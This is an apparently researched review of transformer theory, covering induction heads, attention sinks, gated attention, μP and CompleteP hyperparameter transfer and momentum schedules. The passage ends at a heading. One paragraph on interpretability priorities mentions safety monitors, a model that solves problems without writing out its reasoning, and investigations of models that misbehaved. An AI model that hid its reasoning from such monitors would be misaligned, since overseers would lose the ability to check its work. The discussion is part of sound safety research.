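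This is strong evidence that the heads are necessary for such tasks, but they don't work alone. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the MLP from the layer that contains the strongest induction head damaged copying at least as much as removing the head did. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the score for completing repeated sequences changed by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. An MLP has many other functions, so removing it is a crude test. Still, copying in real models seems to depend on MLPs, which the theory of attention-only models doesn't cover.

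### How much in-context learning the heads explain

Elhage and colleagues expected induction heads to account for much of the in-context learning in language models of any size. For prompts that demonstrate a task through a few solved examples, the evidence now points to function-vector heads instead. The output of such a head encodes the task, such as "give the opposite of this word". If researchers add this output to a prompt without examples, the model often performs the task.

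Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads on 19 natural-language tasks with 100 prompts each. They removed the heads that scored highest as one kind, but kept any that were also in the top 2% for the other kind. Accuracy depended mainly on the function-vector heads. They also found that many of these heads behave like induction heads earlier in training, so the copying circuit may be a step toward the mechanism that matters more later.

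Which heads matter most depends on how in-context learning is measured. Another common measure is how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the beginning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applies both measures to conventional models, models that gained layers during training, and models that run the same layers repeatedly. In all three types, removing function-vector heads hurt performance on tasks with examples more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads hurt the prediction of later tokens more, and the harm grew with the token's position. The models that had gained layers or reused them depended more on induction heads than the conventional models did.

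Induction heads therefore explain how language models repeat sequences and part of why a long context helps them. They explain much less of how a model learns a new task from examples, an ability that the linear-attention theories treat as gradient descent. Across the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*, a model's strongest induction score correlated only loosely with its gain from context (0.57), and with so few models this could easily be chance.

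### Weights derived from word counts

Theorists had to look at a trained model before they could explain induction heads. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) instead used only counts from the training text to calculate what the weights should be early in training.

The transformer has any number of attention layers, with one head per layer and position information, but no MLPs. Each token has its own coordinate rather than a compressed embedding, so each weight matrix has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Training starts with all the weights at or near zero, so the model initially gives every next token the same probability. The gradient for the output matrix is then the difference between the true next-token frequencies and these equal probabilities, so it depends only on how often each pair of tokens occurs.

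Im and colleagues extended this calculation to the other matrices, keeping only the largest term of each gradient. Three tables of word statistics, which they call basis functions, are enough to build all the results.

| Basis function | It links two tokens when | Examples from TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram, B | One often comes directly after the other | "red" and "ball" |
| Interchangeability, BᵀB | They often come after the same tokens | "happy" and "sad" |
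| Context, Φ | One often occurs anywhere earlier in the text | "fish" and "pond", "birds" and "flew" |

The entry of B for token i followed by token j is

B_ij = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/|V|,

where P(i) is the share of all tokens that are i, P(j | i) is how often j follows i, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. If "red" makes up 0.1% of a text and "ball" follows it 20% of the time, the entry is about 0.0002. The subtracted term is the even guess, and it is negligible here.

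After many small steps that add up to a dynamic time τ, the weights are approximately

output matrix ≈ τB,

value matrices ≈ (τ²/2) ΦᵀBᵀ,

attention matrices ≈ (τ⁴/8) Q.

The matrix Q combines all three statistics. Its entry for two tokens is large when seeing one earlier in the text helps predict what follows the other. At τ = 0.02, the three coefficients are 0.02, 0.0002 and 0.00000002, so the model learns which token follows which while its attention is still almost even. This agrees with work by Chang and Bergen (2022), which *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) recounts. They found that a language model's predictions first resemble the frequencies of single tokens, then of bigrams, and only later depend on the wider context.

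The link between "bird" and "flew" comes from the value and output matrices together. Their product, ΦᵀBᵀB, first maps "bird" to words that tend to occur later in texts that mention birds, such as "flew", and then maps those words to others that can take the same place in a sentence. Having "bird" in the context therefore raises the logits of "flew" and of other verbs that appear in the same positions, even if they have rarely occurred near "bird". This simple form of generalisation comes entirely from counts.

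### How closely real weights match the formulas

Im and colleagues first tested the formulas on a three-layer model with exactly the architecture the theory assumes. They trained it on TinyStories with a vocabulary of the 3,000 most common words. They then compared the trained weights with the calculated ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity never fell below 0.998 in 100 passes over the data.

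A learning rate of 0.05 is a harder test because the weights move much further. The similarity was still at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing among 3,000 words, to 5.35, so the formulas stay informative after the model has learned a good deal.

The long agreement is an experimental result, but the theorem guarantees agreement only for a much shorter time. For three layers, it requires a dynamic time of at most 1/36, which allows five steps at the lower learning rate and none at the higher one.

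Im and colleagues compared the theory with a real language model, Pythia-1.4B, using word counts from 100,000 samples of web text. Pythia has MLPs, several heads per layer and compressed embeddings, so its weights don't correspond one to one to the theory's matrices. They therefore passed each token through the model on its own, calculated which tokens each layer treats as similar, and compared these similarities with those the formulas imply. Early in training, the match was very strong in all layers, except for the attention weights of the first layer. It then weakened, starting in the earlier layers, as the model learned more than fixed associations. Leaving out the MLPs' contribution made little difference except in the first layer.

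This is a real prediction because the formulas contain no constants fitted to Pythia. However, the comparison ends at training step 512 of 143,000. Token frequency is also a factor in all the basis functions, so part of the agreement may only show that both the theory and the model give common tokens a large role. Comparing the similarities among tokens of equal frequency would settle this. Im and colleagues say the predicted features have only small effects on the text the model produces at this stage. They suggest that later abilities build on these early associations. Testing this would require an intervention, such as training on text with a particular association removed and checking which later abilities suffer.

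Other theorists, including Karkada and colleagues, have derived the arrangement of word vectors from counts of which words occur together. *Attention Mean Fields* points out that these derivations usually concern simple models and describe one fixed arrangement. In a language model, every layer changes the arrangement, so these theories apply most directly to the first layer's input.

### Why attention collects on one token

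Many heads in language models put most of their attention on one token, often the first in the text, whatever that token is. Elhage and colleagues saw this in their two-layer models, where an induction head attends to the first token when it finds no earlier match. The head's attention weights must add up to one, but the value vector at the first token is small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the prediction. A token that serves this purpose is called an attention sink.

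*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) reviews earlier explanations of these attention sinks. Xiao and colleagues and Gu and colleagues attributed them to softmax normalisation. Sun and colleagues proposed that sinks let a head add the same vector at every position. Barbero and colleagues argued that sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from becoming too similar. Guo and colleagues found in a toy model that a head can be active on some kinds of text and inactive on others, where it attends to a sink.

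Varre and colleagues noticed that a head could add a constant vector just as well by spreading its attention over many tokens, so they asked whether training favours a single token even when the task doesn't require it. Their model has a trainable value vector and a trainable score a_i for each token. Softmax turns the scores into weights s_i, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. The task is to push this output as far as possible in one fixed direction, under the loss used for two-class classification.

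Let u_i be the length of token i's value vector along the desired direction, and let ū be the average of these lengths, weighted by attention. Gradient flow then gives

da_i/dt = γ s_i (u_i − ū) and du_i/dt = γ c s_i,

where γ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class and c is a constant. Suppose three tokens start with equal attention and values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.2, so the score of the first token rises, the second stays the same and the third falls. The first token now gets more attention, which makes its value grow faster than the others, which raises its score further. Varre and colleagues proved that all the attention ends up on the token that started with the largest value, although any division of the attention could have solved the task. The concentration can be slow, because their bound on the other tokens' attention shrinks only with the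 logarithm of time.

Attention concentrates because each token is compared with the average, and this comparison comes from dividing by the sum of all the weights. If each weight is instead a sigmoid of its own score, without division, the tokens don't compete and attention doesn't concentrate. Even with division, the effect was usually too weak to concentrate attention on one token in simulations where the weights were proportional to the scores themselves and so could be negative. With squared scores, attention could concentrate on one token. The loss also matters, because under squared error the model eventually reaches its target and stops learning before attention has fully concentrated.

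### Testing the explanation of sinks

Varre and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to repeat a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier among random ones. An induction head has nothing to copy at the random positions. The researchers counted a head as a sink if it put more than 90% of its attention at those positions on the first token. Softmax and other attention functions with positive, normalised weights consistently produced more sinks than functions without normalisation or with negative weights.

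They also compared two language models with 7 billion parameters, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, which Ramapuram and colleagues had trained with the same settings and compute. On random samples of text, the softmax model's heads put a much larger share of their attention on a single token. Since the models differ by design only in their attention function, the comparison is close to an intervention and is good evidence that normalisation concentrates attention in large models. It doesn't show whether this happens because tokens compete for attention or because heads need somewhere to put attention they don't need elsewhere, since both depend on normalisation. Concentrated attention also isn't always a sink, because an induction head that has found its match is just as concentrated.

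In the toy model, the winning token's value vector keeps growing because it has to supply the whole output, but the resting positions that Elhage and colleagues observed have small value vectors. The competition may explain why attention settles on one token, but the toy model doesn't include heads that add nothing by resting there. The theory also doesn't explain why the first token wins, since it assumes that this token has the largest initial value at every position.

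The theory of sinks leaves out MLPs, which might also affect whether training ends with attention on a single token. In *JoMA*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) solved a layer in which attention feeds an MLP. For a simplified attention function without the division, they found that a token's attention score always equals a constant plus half the sum of the squares of the MLP's weights for that token. Attention and the MLP's weights therefore grow together, and one equation describes both. If the MLP is linear, attention ends up on a single token, as in the model of Varre and colleagues. If it is nonlinear, attention first narrows to the tokens that most often occur together with the current one, then widens to include rarer ones. Tian and colleagues report that the open models OPT and Pythia showed the predicted pattern.

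### Gated attention

The best-known remedy for attention sinks is a gate on each head. The model computes a number between 0 and 1 from the current token's vector and multiplies the head's output by it. If the gate is 0.01, the head adds almost nothing whichever tokens it attends to, so it no longer needs a sink token.

In 2025, Qiu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared more than 30 variants of attention in a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters and in dense models with 1.7 billion, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Adding a sigmoid gate to each head's output consistently improved performance and largely removed the attention sinks. After analysing the variants that worked, they attributed this to the gate adding a nonlinearity and letting the model switch heads off.

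Bondarenko and colleagues had already proposed a gate in 2023, after observing that some heads in trained transformers leave the token vectors unchanged by attending to uninformative tokens. They wanted to remove the extreme internal values that accompany this behavior, because such values make a model hard to compress. The gate therefore came from observations of trained models, not from a solved model, and experiments then selected the best version. Varre and colleagues' later theory helps explain why sinks form, but it doesn't predict where to place the gate or how much it should improve the loss.

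### Objections to explaining large models by small ones

A simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but misrepresent it on new ones, as Friedman and colleagues showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the trained networks, for example by keeping only the main directions of the internal vectors. The simplified versions reproduced the originals well on inputs like those in training. They were less faithful on new kinds of input, such as deeper nesting, and in some cases generalised better than the originals.

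Friedman and colleagues simplified networks that they had already trained. The objection applies even more strongly to solvable models, because theorists simplify the architecture before training and don't derive it from a particular large model. In the work on sinks, for example, Varre and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier with one softmax head on inputs in which every token reveals the correct class. The head attended to very few tokens, so changing a single token could easily reverse the classifier's answer. This weakness gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers, because different heads relied on different tokens. Anyone extrapolating from the one-head model would have wrongly expected larger models to be fragile in the same way.

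The remedy is to test an explanation on inputs that neither model has seen. The induction-head explanation passed such a test on random tokens. The formulas for early weights have not yet been tested this way, because the comparison with Pythia used ordinary web text for both the theory and the model.

A harder problem is that most of what a large model has learned, such as facts, styles and programming languages, has no counterpart in any solved model. Elhage and colleagues point out that MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also exchange information with MLPs, so an attention-only theory can account for less than a third of the model.

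Theorists have begun to include MLPs in their models. In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) studied why a model that has learned a fact may fail to give it when asked. Their model has one attention layer and one MLP, and is pre-trained on each fact in one or more phrasings, such as "was born in" or "comes from". The MLP stores the answer under the combination of subject and phrasing. Fine-tuning on questions then has to connect the question format to these phrasings, but the questions needn't cover every fact.

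Suppose there are 100 phrasings and fine-tuning uses 20 facts. If each fact appeared in one random phrasing during pre-training, the 20 facts cover about 18 of the phrasings. If each appeared in five, they cover about 64, and 100 such facts cover nearly all. The model still can't retrieve facts stored only under phrasings that fine-tuning didn't cover, and it may give a false answer instead. Xu and Chen report that GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B followed the predicted trends on questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Agreement on trends is weaker evidence than finding the predicted features inside those models, but the theory does explain why fine-tuning on some facts can make others retrievable.

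Progress on MLPs may also come from studying large models directly, without a solved model. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues thought that understanding MLPs would require individually meaningful neurons, and they had found few. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. The neurons they selected usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

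The largest research groups have given up complete mechanistic accounts as their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, where Elhage and colleagues had done their work. The Anthropic team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but it now favours research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

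Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are making progress and already support the monitors that Anthropic runs. The need for such tools is also growing. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its output reveals less about how it reached an answer. Investigators also want to know what a particular model was computing on the particular occasion when it misbehaved.

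Some researchers still defend the original goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field keeps finding simpler circuits that describe models more faithfully, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is going on. Solved models fit this longer programme better than the new one. A monitor has to work on the model a company is about to release, and researchers can't yet use a theory of a one-layer transformer to work out what that model is computing. They can use it to decide what to look for, as they did with two-layer models and induction heads, and to explain why a pattern forms, which a monitor doesn't do.

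## Choosing training settings on small models for large ones

Before training a language model, engineers have to choose hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the size of the random initial weights. Trying many values on the full model would take too much compute, so they would like to tune a small model and reuse its settings. The theory of very wide and very deep networks shows when they can. It describes how the size of the numbers inside a network depends on width and depth, and researchers use it to find settings that keep those sizes constant as the network grows. Unlike the solved models of attention and the output layer, it doesn't describe what a trained network computes.

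### Signals at the start of training

Some transformers can't learn because of their initial weights. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, calculated how a sequence of tokens changes as it passes through an untrained transformer. They describe the sequence by one number, ρ, the typical cosine similarity between two tokens' vectors. If ρ reaches 1, all the tokens have the same vector and later layers can't tell them apart, which is called rank collapse. Attention causes rank collapse when the query and key weights are small, because each head then attends almost equally to all tokens and every position receives the same average.

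Large query and key weights cause the opposite problem, entropy collapse. Each token attends to only a few others. The random weights, rather than the context, determine which ones, and training can hardly change that.

The boundary between the two comes from the random energy model, which Dohmatob also used. At the start of training the attention scores are Gaussian random numbers, and they take the place of that model's random energies. For T tokens, write the standard deviation of the scores as β√(ln T). If the token vectors are perpendicular, attention condenses onto a few tokens once β exceeds √2. The standard deviation is then √(2 ln T), the same threshold that a softmax has to pass before the one-third law applies. Similar tokens raise the threshold. A share ρ of the variance is common to all the scores that a token computes, and it cancels in the softmax. Only the remaining share,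 1 − ρ, distinguishes one token from another, so the critical value is

β_c = √(2/(1 − ρ)).

Above β_c, the squares of a token's attention weights add up to 1 − β_c/β, however long the sequence. The inverse of this sum is the effective number of tokens attended to, which is 4.7 when tokens are perpendicular and β = 1.8. Below β_c, the sum goes to zero as sequences get longer. At realistic lengths the change is gradual, and near the threshold the sum is roughly T^(β²/β_c² − 1), where T is the number of tokens. With 1,024 tokens, a head at 90% of the threshold effectively attends to fewer than four of them, so it is safest to start training with β well below β_c.

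The usual settings do. For BERT, Google's 2018 language model, Giorlandino and Goldt estimate β at about 0.016. The practical danger is therefore rank collapse, and the protection against it is the residual connection, which adds each token's own vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the output of attention. If the value weights multiply the squared length of a vector by v, the equations for β below β_c give a new similarity of

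ρ(v + α²)/(vρ + α²).

While ρ is small, it grows by a factor of 1 + v/α² per layer. The experiments used v = 0.2, so ρ grows by 20% per layer for α = 1 and 5% for α = 2. Over 60 layers, 5% growth compounds to a factor of 19. Growth of 20% would compound to a factor of 56,000, so for α = 1, ρ reaches 1 long before the last layer. The MLPs make the tokens even more similar.

Giorlandino and Goldt combined these conditions in a trainability diagram for a 60-layer BERT-style model, with β on one axis and α on the other. Entropy collapse occurs when β is above √2. When β is lower, training works only if α is above a minimum that depends on the number of layers, and rank collapse occurs below that minimum. They then trained models to fill in missing words in TinyStories. With β near 0.02, 60-layer models learned at α = 1.5 and α = 2 but failed at α = 1. With β = 1.8, 12-layer models failed at all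 three values of α, although 12 layers are too few for rank collapse. These few runs fit the diagram well. However, the models normalise their vectors after each block, as the original transformer did, while most current models normalise them before.

The theory applies only to the start of training. Many heads in a trained model have to pass the threshold, as those in Pythia do, but by then they have learned which tokens to attend to.

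### Why the learning rate must shrink with width

Even with a good initialisation, the learning rate still has to be chosen. μP (*maximal update parametrisation*), the scheme that Barkeshli and colleagues tried, adjusts it to the model's width. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) derived μP's rules for Adam in *Tensor Programs V* by requiring that the vectors in every layer, and the changes training makes to them, stay the same size at any width.

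A single n × n matrix W shows how this works. Let y = Wx, where the entries of x have a size of about 1. Each entry of y is a sum of n products. At initialization the signs of these products are random, so the sum grows only as √n, and weights of size 1/√n keep each entry of y at a size of about 1.

The products from an update all have the same sign. For one training example, the gradient for the weight W_ij is g_i x_j, where g_i is the gradient for y_i. Adam rescales all the entries of the gradient to a similar size, so each weight changes by about η, with the sign of −g_i x_j. All n changes in a row then push y_i the same way, and for Gaussian inputs

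|Δy_i| ≈ η Σ_j |x_j| ≈ 0.8 ηn.

With η = 0.001, one step changes y_i by 0.2 at a width of 256 and by 3.3 at a width of 4,096, over three times the size of y_i. Dividing the learning rate by 16 brings the change at the larger width back to 0.2, so the learning rate has to be proportional to 1/n.

Attention scores behave in a similar way. A score is a sum of d products of query and key entries. These are unrelated at the start, so the sum has a size of about √d, which is why transformers usually divide by √d. Training makes queries and keys correlated, and the sum then grows as d. Suppose the products average 0.2. Dividing by √d gives a score of 1.6 for d = 64 and 3.2 for d = 256, while dividing by d gives 0.2 for both. (Many models get wider by adding heads of a fixed size, and for them the two rules differ only by a constant factor.)

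In the output layer, a logit is the sum of n products, each of an output weight and an entry of the final vector. Training moves the final vector toward the correct token's output weights, so the changes in these products also mostly have the same sign and add up. If the initial weights had size 1/√n, changing each entry by about 1 would change the logit by about √n. μP therefore starts the output weights at size 1/n. The embedding needs no correction because it looks up a single vector without summing.

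| When the width grows m-fold | Initial weights | Learning rate for Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Matrices in the layers | Divided by √m | Divided by m |
| Output matrix | Divided by m | Divided by m |

With these rules, training has a well-defined limit at infinite width in which the network still learns features, unlike in the lazy regime. The best learning rate should therefore approach a fixed value as the width grows. This is useful only if it gets close to that value while the loss is still improving with width, since otherwise the small model would already be as good as the large one. This happens in experiments, but Yang and colleagues call the reason a theoretical puzzle. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou has since given the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths, for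 linear MLPs.

### The test on a GPT-3-size model

In the best-known test of μP, Yang and colleagues tuned the training settings on a model with 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings, and did about as well on benchmarks as the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

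Yang and colleagues report two flaws in that comparison. The baseline mistakenly used a different way of encoding token positions, and the new model used 32-bit arithmetic while the baseline used 16-bit. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the 0.05 gain came from the settings.

A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation gives a fairer comparison because direct tuning and transfer used the same amount of compute for tuning. This was enough to try 5 settings on the full model or 64 on a model a quarter as wide. Yang and colleagues repeated each search 25 times, and the median translation score was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer. Without μP, the small model's best settings made the full model's training diverge.

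### Carrying settings to deeper models

μP says nothing about depth. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared rules that divide each layer's contribution by L^a, where L is the number of layers. Random contributions of size L^(−a) add up to L^(1/2 − a), so a must be at least 1/2 to keep the sum bounded. The main candidates were 1/2 and 1.

Dey and colleagues argue for a = 1 using a toy network of width one, in which each layer adds L^(−a) w₂w₁h to its input h. Each layer's update should contribute about 1/L to the total change, which requires weight changes proportional to L^(a−1). The change in a layer's output then has a part that is linear in the weight changes, of size 1/L, and a part containing the product Δw₁Δw₂, of size L^(a−2). The ratio of the second part to the first is L^(a−1). With a = 1/2, this ratio is a tenth at 100 layers and keeps shrinking as the network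 gets deeper, so the layers behave more and more like linear functions of their weights, as in the lazy regime. With a = 1, the ratio is the same at any depth. Dey and colleagues call the resulting rules CompleteP.

"Don't be lazy: CompleteP enables compute-efficient deep transformers" reports experiments on models with 2 to 128 layers, in which the best learning rate stayed the same across depths only under CompleteP. The paper also compares CompleteP with μP in models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

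| Shape | Loss with μP | Loss with CompleteP | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.286 | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.330 | 34.4% |

The larger saving is less impressive than it looks. Even with CompleteP, the 179-layer model did worse than the 32-layer model with μP, so its shape makes sense only on hardware with little memory, which can load one layer at a time. All the models used settings tuned at two layers. Retuning the μP model at 32 layers would probably have reduced the gap, but would also have used compute.

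The case for a = 1 is also weaker than the toy network suggests. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* that learning rates also transferred across depth with a = 1/2, and that their largest model did slightly better with a = 1/2 than with a = 1. They also corrected CompleteP's rule for one of AdamW's constants in the embedding layer. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived CompleteP's depth rules from conditions on the size of the weight matrices, without the argument about lazy layers. The rules may therefore be useful even if that argument doesn't explain why.

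Mlodozeniec and colleagues at Apple added rules for batch size and training length. Under these rules, the learning rate doubles when the batch size is four times as large, and halves when the model trains on four times as many tokens at the same batch size. They then tuned the settings separately for 13 types of component in a model with 50 million parameters. A model with one set of values for all components needed 2.3 times as much training to match it. When they transferred both sets of values to a run with about 600 times the compute, the advantage fell from 2.3 to 1.32 times. The decline resembles the one that Wen and colleagues found for new optimizers, and it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain in a far larger model.

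### Use by laboratories

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several model families trained with variants of μP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The evidence for the largest commercial models is indirect. Meta used an internal method called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files suggest that xAI used μP for Grok-2, and OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the μP work.

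The more recent *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Its developers chose the learning rate using small runs that together took about 1% of the compute of the full run. The loss had no sudden spikes, which the developers regard as confirmation that the learning rate was right. The absence of spikes shows that the rate wasn't far too high, but a rate that was somewhat too low would also have given a smooth curve.

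Each new architecture needs its own derivation. Chickering and colleagues gave one for grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and *Complete-muE* (2026) covers mixture-of-experts models.

### Weight decay and the embedding layer

Kosson and colleagues accept that learning rates transfer under μP but dispute the reason. They start from an identity for a single layer:

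relative change in output = A × relative change in weights,

where A measures how much better an update lines up with the layer's inputs than the existing weights do. μP assumes that updates line up fully and weights only at random, so A grows as √n and the relative change in the weights has to shrink as 1/√n.

In LLaMA-style models, Kosson and colleagues found that this holds only briefly before A falls to about 1 at every width. One reason is that the derivation of μP considers one example at a time, while each batch in these experiments contained about a million tokens. If the tokens' gradients are uncorrelated, an update changes each token's output through that token's own contribution and through random interference from the others. With a million tokens and a width of 2,048, the interference is about 23 times as large as the token's own contribution.

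Once A is the same at every width, wide and narrow models need the same relative change in their weights, which weight decay can provide. At each step, AdamW with learning rate η and weight decay λ shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth from the updates, and the relative change per step is proportional to √(ηλ). For a model 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16, so the relative change falls to a quarter of the narrow model's unless λ is adjusted. Raising λ 16-fold makes the relative change the same in both models, and in experiments the learning rate transferred well only with this adjustment.

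On this view, the smaller learning rate matters mainly early in training, when it acts as a long warm-up. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping μP's scaling and raising the learning rate exponentially from a low starting value. This also gave good transfer, though it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. A linear warm-up worked less well, even when it lasted for half of training.

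Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested which part of μP matters most. They trained GPT-style models of up to about a billion parameters with all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate μP from standard rules. Nearly all the benefit came from not dividing the embedding layer's learning rate by the width. Dividing every learning rate by the width makes the embedding learn too slowly, and training becomes unstable near the best learning rate. Restoring the embedding's rate made the standard rules transfer about as well as μP.

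These findings are compatible because the standard rules in Kalra and Barkeshli's comparison already divide the inner layers' learning rate by the width, so their experiments don't test the rule that Kosson and colleagues question. The role of weight decay is less settled. Kalra and Barkeshli found that the learning rate transferred reliably for some models without weight decay, and that adding it couldn't fix unstable models. When they increased the training data along with the model, as developers usually do, weight decay made the final loss more sensitive to errors in the transferred learning rate. They used one random seed per setting, so small differences between their models are weak evidence.

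### Fitting the learning rate instead

Engineers can also do without the theory and fit a formula to the best learning rates of small models. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and obtained

η = 38.46 N^(−0.22) D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the model size lowers the best learning rate by 14%, and doubling the data lowers it by 22%. The amount of data thus matters more than the size of the model, while the original μP theory covers only width.

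The formula gave better benchmark results than an extended version of μP on both a 4-billion-parameter and a 12-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens. After a final phase with a falling learning rate, the smaller model scored 43.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with the formula and 42.2% with μP. On a similar Chinese test, the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

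They attribute the result partly to newer architectures. Attention scores grew with width under standard rules, as Yang and colleagues had reported, but query-key normalisation prevented this, so μP had less to correct. Separate learning rates for four groups of weights also brought almost no gain, in contrast to the result at Apple. The two experiments differ a good deal, since the Apple team used many more groups and also tuned initial weights, weight decay and Adam's other settings.

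If Zhou and colleagues ran every setting they list, each method's search took about as much compute as training the 12-billion-parameter model, or more. A fitted formula saves compute only when developers reuse it for much larger models, and they then have to trust it outside the range it was fitted on.

### Which theory deserves the credit

μP was a real prediction. Yang and colleagues derived the rules from the limit of infinite width and then showed that they worked in models far larger than those they had tuned. The later criticism concerns why the rules work, and it leaves the savings in tuning intact. It does mean that these savings are weak evidence for the assumptions behind the derivation.

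Toy transformers account for little of this success. The argument about random and aligned sums applies to almost any network, and Yang and colleagues also confirmed transfer in image networks without attention. Kalra and Barkeshli found that the first layer's learning rate was just as important in such networks. Only the division by d concerns attention. The toy network behind CompleteP has no attention either, and Dey and colleagues offer it as a possible explanation of what they had already measured. Giorlandino and Goldt solved a problem specific to transformers, but the usual initial weights were already far from entropy collapse, so their theory is more useful for building unusually deep models than for saving compute in ordinary ones.

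Scaling rules determine how a setting should change with model size, but not its value at any one size, so engineers still have to search for that value on a small model. Giorlandino and Goldt's equations for a solved transformer give a number, the minimum strength of the residual connection for a given depth. A solved model of training that did the same for the learning rate would remove much of the search.

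## Cheaper training and architectures suggested by solved models

Researchers have also used solved models to propose changes to the optimizer, the output layer and attention. The best-tested proposal is a momentum schedule, which reduced the compute needed to train language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. There is less evidence for the other proposals, and some of the advice drawn from the one-third law is hard to reconcile with experiments.

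### Momentum with a growing memory

Most optimizers use momentum, moving the weights along a running average of recent gradients. AdamW's usual setting of 0.9 makes this average cover about 10 steps, however long training has lasted. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (Ferbach, Everett and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice in a random-features model like that of Maloney, Roberts and Sully. The variance of the data along the j-th direction falls as j^(−2α), and differential equations describe the loss curve.

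In this model, momentum with a fixed window doesn't change the exponent of the loss. The gradient hardly changes over 10 steps, so averaging it has about the same effect as raising the learning rate of plain SGD. Improving the exponent requires a window that grows during training. But a growing window also accumulates gradient noise, and Nesterov's classical method, which works well without noise, diverges here. Ferbach and colleagues therefore reduced the weight given to the average. With their best schedule, t steps achieve as much as t^(2 − 1/(2α)) steps of SGD, up to a constant factor. For α = 1 the power is 1.5, so 10,000 steps achieve roughly as much as a million steps of SGD. The gain disappears as α falls to 1/2.

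The method also gave a better exponent than SGD when they trained LSTMs, an older kind of language model, on text. SGD is a weak baseline, because developers train language models with AdamW. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) therefore built the schedule into an AdamW-like optimizer called ADANA. At step t, its averages cover about 1 + t/8 steps, which is 126 at step 1,000 and 12,501 at step 100,000. ADANA adds the averaged gradient to the current one with a weight of (1 + t)^(1−κ).

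This formula for the schedule's shape comes from the solvable model, which also predicts instability when κ is too small and no gain when κ reaches 1. Transformers behaved the same way. The best κ, about 0.85, had to be tuned by experiment, and Ferbach and colleagues call explaining this value an open problem.

The paper compares ADANA with a tuned AdamW on models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The paper calls this a 40% saving, but it is 29% of AdamW's compute. The advantage grew with model size. For the two largest models, the learning rates came from a formula fitted to smaller ones, so a small tuning error could have favoured either optimizer.

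Part of ADANA's gain comes from lowering the weight decay during training rather than from momentum. This change alone made AdamW about 10% more efficient, and developers could adopt it without changing anything else.

The theory predicts that ADANA's long average can make a weight's updates blow up if the weight rarely receives a gradient, as happens in the embedding of a rare token. A variant that tracks how often each weight receives a meaningful gradient stayed stable in a toy model with such sparse updates. On language models, the variant beat AdamW by somewhat less than ADANA did.

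### Whether the savings last

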